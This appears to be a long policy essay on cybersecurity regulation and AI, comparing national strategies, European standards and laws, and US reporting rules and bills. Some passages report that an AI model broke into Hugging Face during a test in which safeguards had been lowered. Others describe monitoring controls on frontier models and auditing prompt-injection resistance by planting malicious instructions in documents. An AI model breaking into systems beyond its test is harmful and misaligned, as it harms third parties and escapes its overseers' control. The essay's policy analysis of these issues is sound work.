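Siemens has called for common cybersecurity rules since 2018, when it started the Charter of Trust with eight partners at the Munich Security Conference. At the launch, a Siemens executive told reporters that "we need a common set of rules to create trust", according to Dark Reading's *Siemens Leads Launch of Global Cybersecurity Initiative*. The group later grew to 16 members and calls for binding rules and standards, according to Siemens' *Charter of Trust* page. Its ten principles, listed in Siemens' *Charter of Trust* (2019) presentation, include responsibility throughout the supply chain and certification for critical infrastructure.

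The argument for a single set of rules is that it would give engineers more time to find and fix flaws. A maker sells the same controller in dozens of countries. If each country has its own tests and paperwork, engineers spend time proving the same thing repeatedly, and customers have to compare certificates that mean different things. A single set of rules would also let suppliers show every customer the same certificate.

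Siemens also has a commercial interest. It has told investors that it could lose access to markets if its products don't meet security requirements, and a single set of rules makes that less likely. Large firms can also absorb the cost of certification more easily than small competitors. The argument could still be right, but companies might keep the money they save instead of spending it on security.

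The better objection is that rules requiring only measures "appropriate to the risk" let each maker judge what is appropriate, even though most of the damage falls on its customers. Suppose that five more years of patches for an old controller would cost the maker £2 million. Without them, attacks would probably cost the maker £500,000 in lost business and its customers £10 million. By ending the patches, the maker saves £1.5 million, but it and its customers together lose £8.5 million. Under a flexible rule, the maker can call that decision proportionate, and a customer such as a water utility must isolate the controller, replace it or accept the risk.

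The IEC 62443 standard is the obvious basis for common rules, but a maker can have a product certified at a low security level and truthfully advertise that it complies. A certificate also describes the product as it was when tested. Circuits Assembly's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing* warns that weaknesses in long-lived products can persist for years after certification, and AI now makes old weaknesses easier to find.

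Strict rules can also do harm. A law that made every operator install patches within three days would force some to stop turbines to fix flaws that no attacker could reach. But the same rules could apply everywhere and be strict only about some things. Makers could be required to supply patches for a stated number of years, disclose AI features and let customers switch them off, while operators keep some freedom over when to install patches. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already puts some duties of this kind on makers. Dividing duties this way answers most of the objection to strict rules, because it leaves each risk with the company best able to reduce it.

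### Small operators

A small parts company has good reason to agree when Siemens asks for security terms, but a controller maker will probably refuse to change its standard contract for a water utility with a three-person security team. The joint principles nevertheless advise operators to negotiate. The NSA advisory also recommends testing every update in a development environment, although a small utility rarely has a spare set of controllers to test on.

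Advice does reach these utilities, but someone at each one still has to find time to act on it. WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing security information, passed on the joint principles the day after they appeared (WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025)) and did the same with the Siemens warning (WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026)).

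In February 2026 a group of large operators, among them AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, formed a coalition called the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that some operators have lost faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help, and that the alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. These four companies have far more money and staff than a local waterworks, but they still depend on small operators. A bank's data centre, for example, may need the local utility's water for cooling, so a crisis plan that covered only large companies would fail those companies too.

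Small operators could gain some of Siemens' bargaining power by buying together. For example, 200 utilities could use the same contract terms for controllers, including a minimum period of free patches, an off switch for AI features and a ban on training models with their data. A maker that rejected those terms would risk losing 200 customers instead of one. Until then, a utility's best protection is to keep its controllers off the internet, find out what remote access its integrator has, and refuse any AI product that needs permission to run the pumps.

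## National strategies compared

A small utility must do more of this work alone in some countries than in others. Governments differ in who leads, how far they compel firms, how they use AI in their own defence, and how they treat foreign suppliers. They also differ in how much they rely on offensive operations (breaking into an adversary's systems to disrupt them).

| Place | Who leads | Compulsion of firms | AI in the state's own defence | Foreign suppliers | Offensive operations |
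|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House, with CISA, the NSA and the Treasury | Mostly voluntary, stricter in some sectors | Planned across federal networks | Prefers domestic technology | A stated priority |
| Britain | Cabinet Office and NCSC | Mostly voluntary, with duties for essential services | Trials, and a planned national shield | Excludes Huawei from 5G but relies on American AI | Openly funded |
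| European Union | Commission proposes rules, national agencies enforce most of them | Extensive | Mostly left to members | Wants to depend on them less | Left to members |
| Estonia | Justice ministry and Information System Authority | EU rules, with stricter ones proposed | Automatic containment proposed | Function-by-function choice proposed | Little published |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and security ministries | Extensive | Encouraged in law | Security reviews, preference for domestic technology | Extensive but unacknowledged |
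| Japan | National Cybersecurity Office | Growing duties for infrastructure | Planned | Screens important infrastructure equipment | Limited to stopping attacks |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | Duties for critical infrastructure | Encouraged | Judges risks case by case | Little published |

### The United States

The Trump administration's national cybersecurity strategy of March 2026 has six parts. The first calls for using American cyber capabilities against adversaries and giving private companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. Others promise companies fewer "costly checklists", favour domestic technology in critical infrastructure, and tell federal agencies to adopt AI and quantum-resistant encryption. According to Digital Watch's *The US releases national cyber strategy, prioritising offense and AI*, officials called the strategy's five pages of substantive text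 intentionally high-level, with detailed guidance to follow.

In the United States, several bodies share the lead. The June executive order divides the work on frontier models among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and the Treasury also hosts Gold Eagle. A water utility might therefore hear about the same flaw from three agencies, none of which regulates water utilities.

CISA, which is supposed to help that utility, has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office, and Democratic members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the effects, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in September the agency was preparing to bring in about 250 people who had tentative job offers. They would replace roughly a quarter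 of those who left, and a new recruit can't immediately replace someone who has spent ten years getting to know utilities.

The agency is also ending several services, including reviews of an organisation's resilience, its readiness for ransomware and its dependence on suppliers (Alger, 2026, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*). Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, who used to recommend these free assessments, says a self-service questionnaire has replaced them. A utility filling in a questionnaire about whether any pump controller is reachable from the internet may not know about a modem that a contractor left behind, but an outside assessor might find it.

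In October, CISA published a strategy that sets a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The reports could show whether the agency can do more for infrastructure with fewer people.

On 29 September Trump signed an order and an accord with industry. The order makes "super intelligence" the executive branch's term for artificial intelligence, but for now the legal definition stays the same. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition and consider whether it should expand or replace the old one. The choice could affect security rules. If a definition covering only the most advanced systems replaced the old one, a law about "super intelligence"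 might no longer cover a utility's simple intrusion detector.

The accord matters more for security. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Their companies agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, including in cyber operations, and stop it from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
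2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer could provide the independent checks that developers' security claims have lacked. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and outsiders have little reason to trust an audit they never see. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, though the accord's text allows that laws may eventually make sense. If the companies published each auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the main findings, customers could at least tell whether the companies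 had kept their word.

### Britain

Britain's new cyber strategy is nearly a year late. The government planned to publish it by the end of 2025, renamed it an action plan, and postponed it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government then missed a publication date in mid-November. That month, a House of Lords committee said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including foreign cyberattacks.

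The Cabinet Office published its *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) on 9 December after a long delay. The plan argues that the most important step is for every organisation to adopt basic security measures, which it says many have not done. But it relies mainly on voluntary action. The exception, according to Martin in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, is a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and some infrastructure operators. The government will also consult on who should be liable for cyber incidents, and warns that it "will not hesitate to intervene further" if the country's resilience falls short. Companies might doubt that warning, because officials first developed the payment ban in 2024.

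The separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose duties on essential services such as waterworks, but Parliament had not yet passed it in early December. The bill awkwardly leaves out the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions and has itself been attacked. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. He ordered a review of every department's defences, but the government has promised only to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

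Under the plan, £2.5 billion over four years will support offensive operations. The latest budget provides another £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. This new defensive money has to be shared among thousands of organisations. The defensive sums also leave out much of what departments and companies spend on protecting themselves, so these figures don't show that Britain spends more on offence than on defence.

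Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, intended to pursue the technology's opportunities and manage its risks. A prime minister can settle disputes between departments that would otherwise drag on, such as whether hospitals may use an agent that the health department wants and the NCSC distrusts. But a committee with both aims could put growth first, and it can't provide the engineers departments need to repair their systems.

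### The European Union, Germany and France

The EU can make laws for its 27 member countries, but each country remains responsible for its own national security. The European Commission proposes laws and directly supervises the makers of the most widely used AI models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, offers expertise, helps countries coordinate and runs a vulnerability database. ENISA has far fewer staff than Germany's BSI, so national agencies do most of the inspecting and nearly all of the work during an attack.

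The EU relies more on binding rules for firms than Britain or the United States does. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, describe its laws as layers, with minimum requirements for essential services, stricter rules for finance, security duties for products, and data protection law underlying them. A company that sells in several member states benefits from common rules, but it may still deal with national agencies that have different resources and practices.

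Germany's law on essential services, in force since December 2025, raised the number of organisations supervised by BSI, the national cybersecurity agency, from about 4,500 to roughly 29,500. BSI belongs to the interior ministry, which is also responsible for federal police who sometimes use software flaws for surveillance. This creates a milder version of the conflict between fixing flaws and exploiting them that arises when an intelligence service handles cyber defence. German governments have argued for years about whether the state should disable attackers' servers abroad.

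ANSSI is separate from the French intelligence services, which makes it easier for a company to report a flaw without worrying that the agency will exploit it. However, the French armed forces have had a published doctrine for offensive cyber operations since 2019.

The two countries also differ over American suppliers. ANSSI's highest label for cloud services requires protection from non-European laws, which largely excludes services under American control. BSI has been more willing to work with American cloud companies on technical safeguards. The French approach protects data better from foreign courts, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a French data centre can't supply a model that its American maker has switched off.

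### Estonia's minimum set of functions

Estonia faced a national wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and its public services depend heavily on digital identity. Raieste and his nine co-authors come from government, companies and a university, and include the head of the country's cyber agency. They start from the premise that a country which defends everything to the same standard defends nothing well. Their paper is a proposal, not government policy, and it sorts a country's systems into three tiers:

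- The "Minimum Viable State" contains functions that the country can't lose for more than minutes, such as population registers, emergency lines, payments between banks, and control of the electricity grid and water.
- Essential services, such as tax, customs and most of the health system, can run in a reduced form for hours or days.
- The wider economy has to meet only basic standards, because the country can tolerate individual failures.

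The water utility's pump controls would fall in the first tier and its billing system in the second. Only the controls would need continuous independent audits and a fallback that staff have rehearsed. This is a better use of a three-person security team than protecting every laptop to the same standard as the pump controls.

It is hard to decide which systems belong in the top tier. If a country has 300 water utilities and includes them all, auditors have 300 control systems to watch from that sector alone. Raieste and colleagues want the law to cap the list, but every ministry will have reasons to add its own systems, since a place in the top tier would probably bring money. They would also include a function only if it has no acceptable reduced mode, yet they want each one to have a fallback, which may be on paper, and a paper fallback for bank payments is a reduced mode. A clearer test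 would be how long the fallback can last before people come to harm.

For each top-tier function, the government would choose whether to run it itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share one with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially with the right to audit and leave. The paper argues that the strategic asset in AI is the systems around the model, not the model. Owning those systems makes it easier to replace a model that a foreign government cuts off, but the replacement still needs testing before it is used for anything important.

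The boldest proposal would let a regulator suspend an unsafe system, as an aviation authority can ground a fleet, subject to a time limit and court review. Estonia did something similar in 2017, when it suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a security flaw. The country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove their identity. At a waterworks with no tested alternative, a suspension would cause the outage it was meant to prevent. The power therefore makes sense only once a fallback exists, or if the regulator uses it to require manual operation.

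The paper also proposes giving defenders legal authority in advance to act on systems inside the country, with AI containing low-consequence incidents under preset rules. It leaves action across borders to coalitions.

### China, Japan and Singapore

China's Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Communist Party commission, which gives it more political weight than most agencies. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, monitoring AI's risks and using AI to improve security. It also raises the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance. Its second version, from September 2025, pairs risks such as poisoned data and loss of human control with technical and organisational measures.

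Besides the two-day rule for reporting flaws, China requires operators of critical infrastructure to report significant incidents within an hour. It also subjects foreign suppliers to security reviews, and after one in 2023 it barred infrastructure operators from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. China denies running the offensive campaigns that Western governments attribute to it. Its officials probably see more of what happens on domestic networks than officials elsewhere do. But they also control what the public learns, so outsiders can't tell whether that visibility makes Chinese infrastructure safer.

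Japan has moved from caution towards limited offence. A law on "active cyber defence", passed in May 2025 and taking effect in stages until 2027, works roughly like this:

1. The government collects data about communications that cross Japan's borders, or pass through it from one foreign country to another.
2. Software filters the data for signs of an attack, such as the addresses of known malicious servers, without officials reading the messages.
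3. If a server threatens serious harm, the police may break into it and disable it. The armed forces may do so against especially sophisticated foreign attacks.
4. An independent commission normally has to approve the operation first.

These limits exist partly because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. They also protect bystanders, because attackers often work through hijacked machines, and an apparently malicious server may be a foreign clinic's router.

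An operation like this can set back a criminal group that depends on a few servers, but it is less useful against freely available tools such as Artex. No police force can disable thousands of Artex control panels one at a time, especially if some belong to legitimate testers and an attacker can rent a new server within minutes. This weakens the case for putting offence first in a strategy against AI-assisted attacks, though offensive operations remain useful against the most damaging groups.

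Singapore relies on a single agency and close contact with a few operators. Owners of critical infrastructure must report incidents and undergo regular audits, but the Cyber Security Agency's guidelines on securing AI systems are voluntary. In February 2026 the government disclosed that an espionage group had targeted all four of its main telecommunications companies. More than 100 defenders from government agencies worked with the companies to remove the intruders, and the government said services were not disrupted. A larger country would struggle to copy this approach because it cannot send so many people to every operator.

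### From plans to results

The British plan came after some of the money had been promised. The US agency CISA received new duties as it lost staff. Japan has given its agencies legal powers that they have not yet used much in public. Readers can therefore learn little from a strategy document about how well a country can defend itself.

Governments also lack a good measure of success, because the number of attacks depends on what attackers do and the number of reports depends on whether victims come forward. Measures of things that defenders control would be more useful. For example, a country that cut the number of industrial controllers exposed to the internet from 1,000 in January to 400 in December would have made its infrastructure harder to attack, even if it suffered serious attacks that year. Officials could also count how many top-tier functions have run on their fallback for a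 full day, and measure how long operators take to install an urgent patch. Governments could report all of these figures without naming companies.

### Why countries share guidance more than anything else

Agencies from many countries have jointly published guidance on secure development, AI agents, industrial equipment and bills of materials. Such guidance is easy to share because a country loses nothing when another follows it. It requires no spending, contains no secrets, and lets each government keep its own laws.

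Shared tests are harder to arrange because the American tests of frontier models are classified, and each model belongs to a company that decides who may examine it before release unless a law requires otherwise. Still, in 2025 government AI institutes, including those of Britain, Singapore and Japan, jointly tested AI agents, including on some cybersecurity tasks. They were comparing methods on available models, which is much less sensitive than sharing a classified test of an unreleased one.

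Incident data can expose victims, embarrass governments and reveal how an intelligence service detected an attack. Countries also count AI-enabled attacks differently. Suppose two countries each suffer 1,000 attacks, 300 of which use AI agents. One counts an attack only if the AI tool's name is found in the evidence, and reports 60. The other counts every fast-moving attack, including all 300 that used AI agents and 200 that used ordinary scripts, and reports 500. The second figure is more than eight times the first, although both countries faced the same threat.

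Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Better reporting alone is unlikely to explain such a jump, but the NCSC had spent the month warning about these attacks, which may have prompted more reports. Without the numbers or a definition of "AI-assisted", other countries can't compare these reports with their own.

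Access to models is the hardest thing to share because controlling it gives a country an advantage. The United States can use access to reward allies, protect its own companies and put pressure on rivals, and a binding promise would reduce that influence. The Five Eyes ministers' promise of "timely access" limits that influence much less. Allies have little to offer in exchange except useful testing, intelligence and a large market.

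### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
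- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. An agreement on frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China, which both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, its declarations do not bind members, and the two countries are accusing each other over distillation and technology controls.

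The fourth guardrail may cause the most trouble. Because criminals can use open-weight models too, a strict reading would restrict models that many Chinese companies and some American and European ones publish, while a loose reading would allow almost everything. The first guardrail is easier to endorse but harder to check, because there is no agreed test for whether people can control a model.

Independent checks look more achievable, since six American companies have already promised outside audits in the White House accord. Burnham suggested that experts might even work inside the laboratories. But access alone would not be enough. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good security reasons for redactions, but it should not be the only judge of what to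 remove. The compact could let a second evaluator see the full report and state publicly whether anything important was redacted.

Incident reporting would be a good place to start. G20 members could build on the American agencies' definition of a "control incident" and agree on a short form that records the kind of system, what it did, what stopped it and whether others are at risk. Governments could share the form without disclosing the victim's name, the model's weights or a working exploit. Even a country that distrusts its neighbours would have a reason to take part, because the same model may be running in its own waterworks.

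## Voluntary guidance or binding security standards

A shared form for reporting AI incidents helps only if companies fill it in, and most security advice on AI is still voluntary. Governments can make it firmer in several ways. Suppose an agency wants AI assistants to have only the permissions their job requires. Pumpworks, the invented company behind the water utility's assistant, could meet that demand in five forms:

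- Guidance recommends limited permissions, and Pumpworks can ignore it.
- A technical standard turns the recommendation into a requirement that someone can check. Pumpworks can still ignore it unless a contract or law refers to it.
- Certification means that an outside body checks the assistant against the standard and issues a certificate.
- A legal duty lets a regulator fine Pumpworks for excessive permissions, or take the product off the market, before anyone suffers harm.
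- Liability makes Pumpworks pay compensation after an attack, if a court finds it responsible.

Governments can combine voluntary and binding measures. For example, a law may require certification, and a court may consult a standard when deciding whether a company was careless.

### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was published on 31 January as voluntary guidance and has already become a security standard. The government wrote the code to become an international standard, and *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), from the British technology ministry, DSIT, says the government will update the code to match that standard.

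The ministry submitted the code to ETSI, one of three bodies that make official European standards. ETSI published a first version in April 2025, with 13 principles that expand into 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. On 8 December it adopted the text as a full European standard, EN 304 223, published as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

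Four of the principles cover design: training staff, building in security, assessing threats and keeping people responsible. Five cover development, including tracking assets, securing suppliers, documenting data and testing. One covers what users need to know, two cover patching and monitoring, and the last covers disposing of old models and data.

In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The table lists five requirements and ways an auditor could test them.

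| Requirement | Possible test at the water utility |
|---|---|
| The AI system has only the permissions it needs on other systems | Compare the assistant's permissions with its tasks, then have it try to open a payroll file |
| The operator logs system and user actions | Carry out 20 known actions and ask staff to find each one in the logs |
| The developer publishes hashes of model components it shares | Recompute the hash of the installed model and compare |
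| Developer and operator create, test and maintain an incident plan | Ask for records of the last exercise, then have staff run the plan |
| The system withstands adversarial attacks | Plant malicious instructions in documents and count how many succeed |

The first four tests have fairly clear results, but the fifth does not, because the standard sets no acceptable failure rate. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformance, but even if an auditor tries 300 attacks and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker can keep trying. A certificate for the fifth requirement would therefore provide less assurance than one for the other four.

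The choice between "shall" and "should" also leaves gaps. The standard requires operators to keep logs, but only recommends analysing them and using independent security testers. It also lets operators choose their controls by considering "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A company that tolerates risks to other people could comply with that provision and leave them exposed.

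### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It names the attacks that makers must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components
- inputs designed to make the model err, the evasion attacks described earlier
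- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model itself.

The list does not mention prompt injection, but the article also requires systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or outputs, and that requirement should cover it.

In the water sector, "high-risk" covers only AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water. A model that monitors pressure and triggers a shutdown would probably count, but the utility's maintenance assistant, which answers questions and orders parts, probably would not. The utility's intrusion detector probably would not count either, because the Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Article 15 may therefore not apply to either of the AI products that caused the utility difficulties.

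The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, including those in water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

The Act already imposes duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and the machines it runs on. Protecting a frontier model's weights is therefore a legal duty in the EU, not only a promise in a company's policy. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European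 Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not define "adequate" protection, so a developer could defend RAND's SL2 as easily as its SL4 until the Commission or a court decides.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products in general, with or without AI. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to report it to a national response team and ENISA, in three steps:

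1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours.
2. It gives more detail, including any measures users can take, within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the second. The reporting duty covers products sold years ago, so it applies to the utility's old controllers as well as its new assistant. The rest of the Act, including the duty to design products securely and supply patches, applies from December 2027. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will generally count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too, so its maker won't have to prove the same thing twice.

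Both laws require security appropriate to the risk, and makers want to know how much is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to settle that, because a maker that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards bodies, were due to deliver the AI Act's standards by April 2025 but missed the deadline. The Commission gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems.

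EN 304 223 does not fill the gap. It is a European standard but not a harmonised one. The catalogue entry in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body EVS, links it to no EU directive or regulation. Pumpworks could meet the whole standard and still have to show separately that it complies with the AI Act. For the Cyber Resilience Act, the three standards bodies agreed in 2025 to write 41 standards, with deadlines from August 2026 to October 2027. If the last standards arrive on the final deadline, makers will have about six weeks to apply them before the full duties start.

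### America's pending reporting rule

Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report cyber incidents to CISA. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which extends the requirement to critical infrastructure, but only once CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and two later targets. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

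The draft would require organisations to report an incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believed it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Poireault (2026), in *US*, cites an estimate that about 316,000 organisations in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to comply. The draft covers larger organisations and some smaller ones in particular sectors, including water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so it would cover the utility.

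CISA could issue a subpoena to an organisation that failed to report and refer it to the Justice Department. In return, the law exempts reports from public disclosure requests and stops regulators from using them as evidence in enforcement actions. These protections address much of the fear that makes companies hesitate to report a break-in to a regulator, but they do not cover the incident itself.

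The text of the final rule is not public. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists what companies have contested in the draft, including who must report, which incidents count, and how the rule fits with others. Utilities complain that a single incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

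The rule could provide a count of attacks from organisations that have to report them, which the warnings of autumn 2026 lacked. The reports would contain little about AI unless CISA asked about it. In November the agency introduced a more detailed voluntary form, with questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders. It could easily add a question about signs of an AI agent.

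### The case for compulsion

The argument for binding rules has four premises:

1. Insecure products harm people who neither made nor bought them.
2. Buyers can't judge a product's security for themselves.
3. Adequate tests exist.
4. The benefits of the rules exceed their costs.

Suppose a security measure would cost a firm £2 million and prevent £1 million of its own expected losses and £3 million of other people's. Paying for it would leave the firm £1 million worse off, so the firm declines. That decision leaves society as a whole £2 million worse off, because the measure would have prevented £4 million in losses. Guidance does not help here, because the firm may already understand the risk fully.

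The break-in at Hugging Face in July is an example of harm to a third party, because Hugging Face had no part in the test that OpenAI was running but had to deal with the intruders. The first premise is sound, but it doesn't show that every insecure product does serious harm to others. For example, a flaw in a program that one office uses offline mostly hurts that office.

The second premise is true of the water utility, which can't inspect a model's training or its supplier's code. If Pumpworks spends more on security than a rival whose assistant looks just as good, it will have to charge more and may lose the sale. Siemens, by contrast, can demand evidence from its suppliers. Certificates and labels could also help small buyers without compulsion. But they don't solve the problem in the £2 million example, because even a fully informed buyer may refuse to pay extra to protect other people.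 Disclosure and labels can therefore address poor information, but harm to third parties is a reason for compulsory minimum requirements.

The third premise holds for only some requirements. An auditor can check permissions, logs and recovery plans today, but can't certify that a language model will resist prompt injection. Opponents of regulation can fairly object that a law requiring "robust" models would make companies pay for tests that mean little. Legislators can avoid this by requiring controls around the model instead, which are easier to test and, judging by the evidence on prompt injection, more reliable.

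Costs and benefits vary too much between rules for the fourth premise to be judged in general. CISA estimated in 2024 that its reporting rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years. Spread over 316,000 organisations, that is about $400 a year each, which is cheap if the reports give even a few hundred of them a timely warning, though nobody has shown that they will. Requiring every small utility to hire independent testers for each AI product would be far more expensive, and a utility might do more good by spending the same money on replacing an exposed modem.

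Even where tests exist, companies may comply with a rule without improving their security. A company can satisfy a logging requirement by storing millions of records that nobody reads. Regulators can reduce this problem by testing results, for example by staging a harmless intrusion and measuring how long staff take to notice it. Such exercises cost more than reviewing documents, so a regulator would have to reserve them for the most important systems.

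At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop while the technology changed, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). One reply is that a law can set duties that will stay relevant as the technology changes, such as limiting permissions and reporting incidents, and leave the details to standards. The British code became a European standard in just over ten months. But EU legislators took this approach and then had to wait for the standards, which supports Burlison's point. Changing technology isn't always the reason rule-making is slow, however. CIRCIA hardly depends on how AI works, and it has still taken more than four years.

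Conflicting rules are a stronger objection for companies that sell in several places. If attackers exploited Pumpworks' email connector in Europe, Pumpworks would have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, and each affected utility might have to report it separately under the law on essential services and under data protection law. American developers also face different state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines those of California, New York and Illinois, which cover safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. California's law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents in most cases. Governments could remove much of the duplication without weakening the duty to report by letting a company file one report for every authority entitled to it. They would find it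 harder to agree on which incidents companies must report.

There is a good case for requiring incident reports, limited permissions, logs and patches, all of which an outsider can check. The case for requiring that a model itself be secure is weak, at least until someone can measure model security better.

### What Congress is considering

None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December, but at that month's hearing House Democrats promised to pursue investigations and new rules starting in January.

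The most ambitious idea is to replace the voluntary federal review of new models with mandatory testing before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so they would not end the differences between states.

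Sponsors from both parties published an outline of the SAFE bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with civil penalties for those that did not. In October, a Democratic and a Republican senator had urged the administration to adopt mandatory standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

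Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release. This is a commentator's reading of a leaked draft, but it gives a good reason to compare companies' general support for regulation with the wording they propose.

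Tests can more easily show that a model can break into a network than that it can resist manipulation. But a model that fails to break in during a test may succeed with better prompts or tools. A check before release would also have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Several of the summer's other incidents also happened during tests, and METR and others blame them partly on developers who had deliberately lowered safeguards for testing. A law aimed at such incidents would also need to set rules for the test environment.

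Another bill, meant for emergencies, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The suspension of Fable 5 showed that the government can already do this through export controls, but a dedicated law could set clearer conditions. Neither export controls nor such a law could shut down copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

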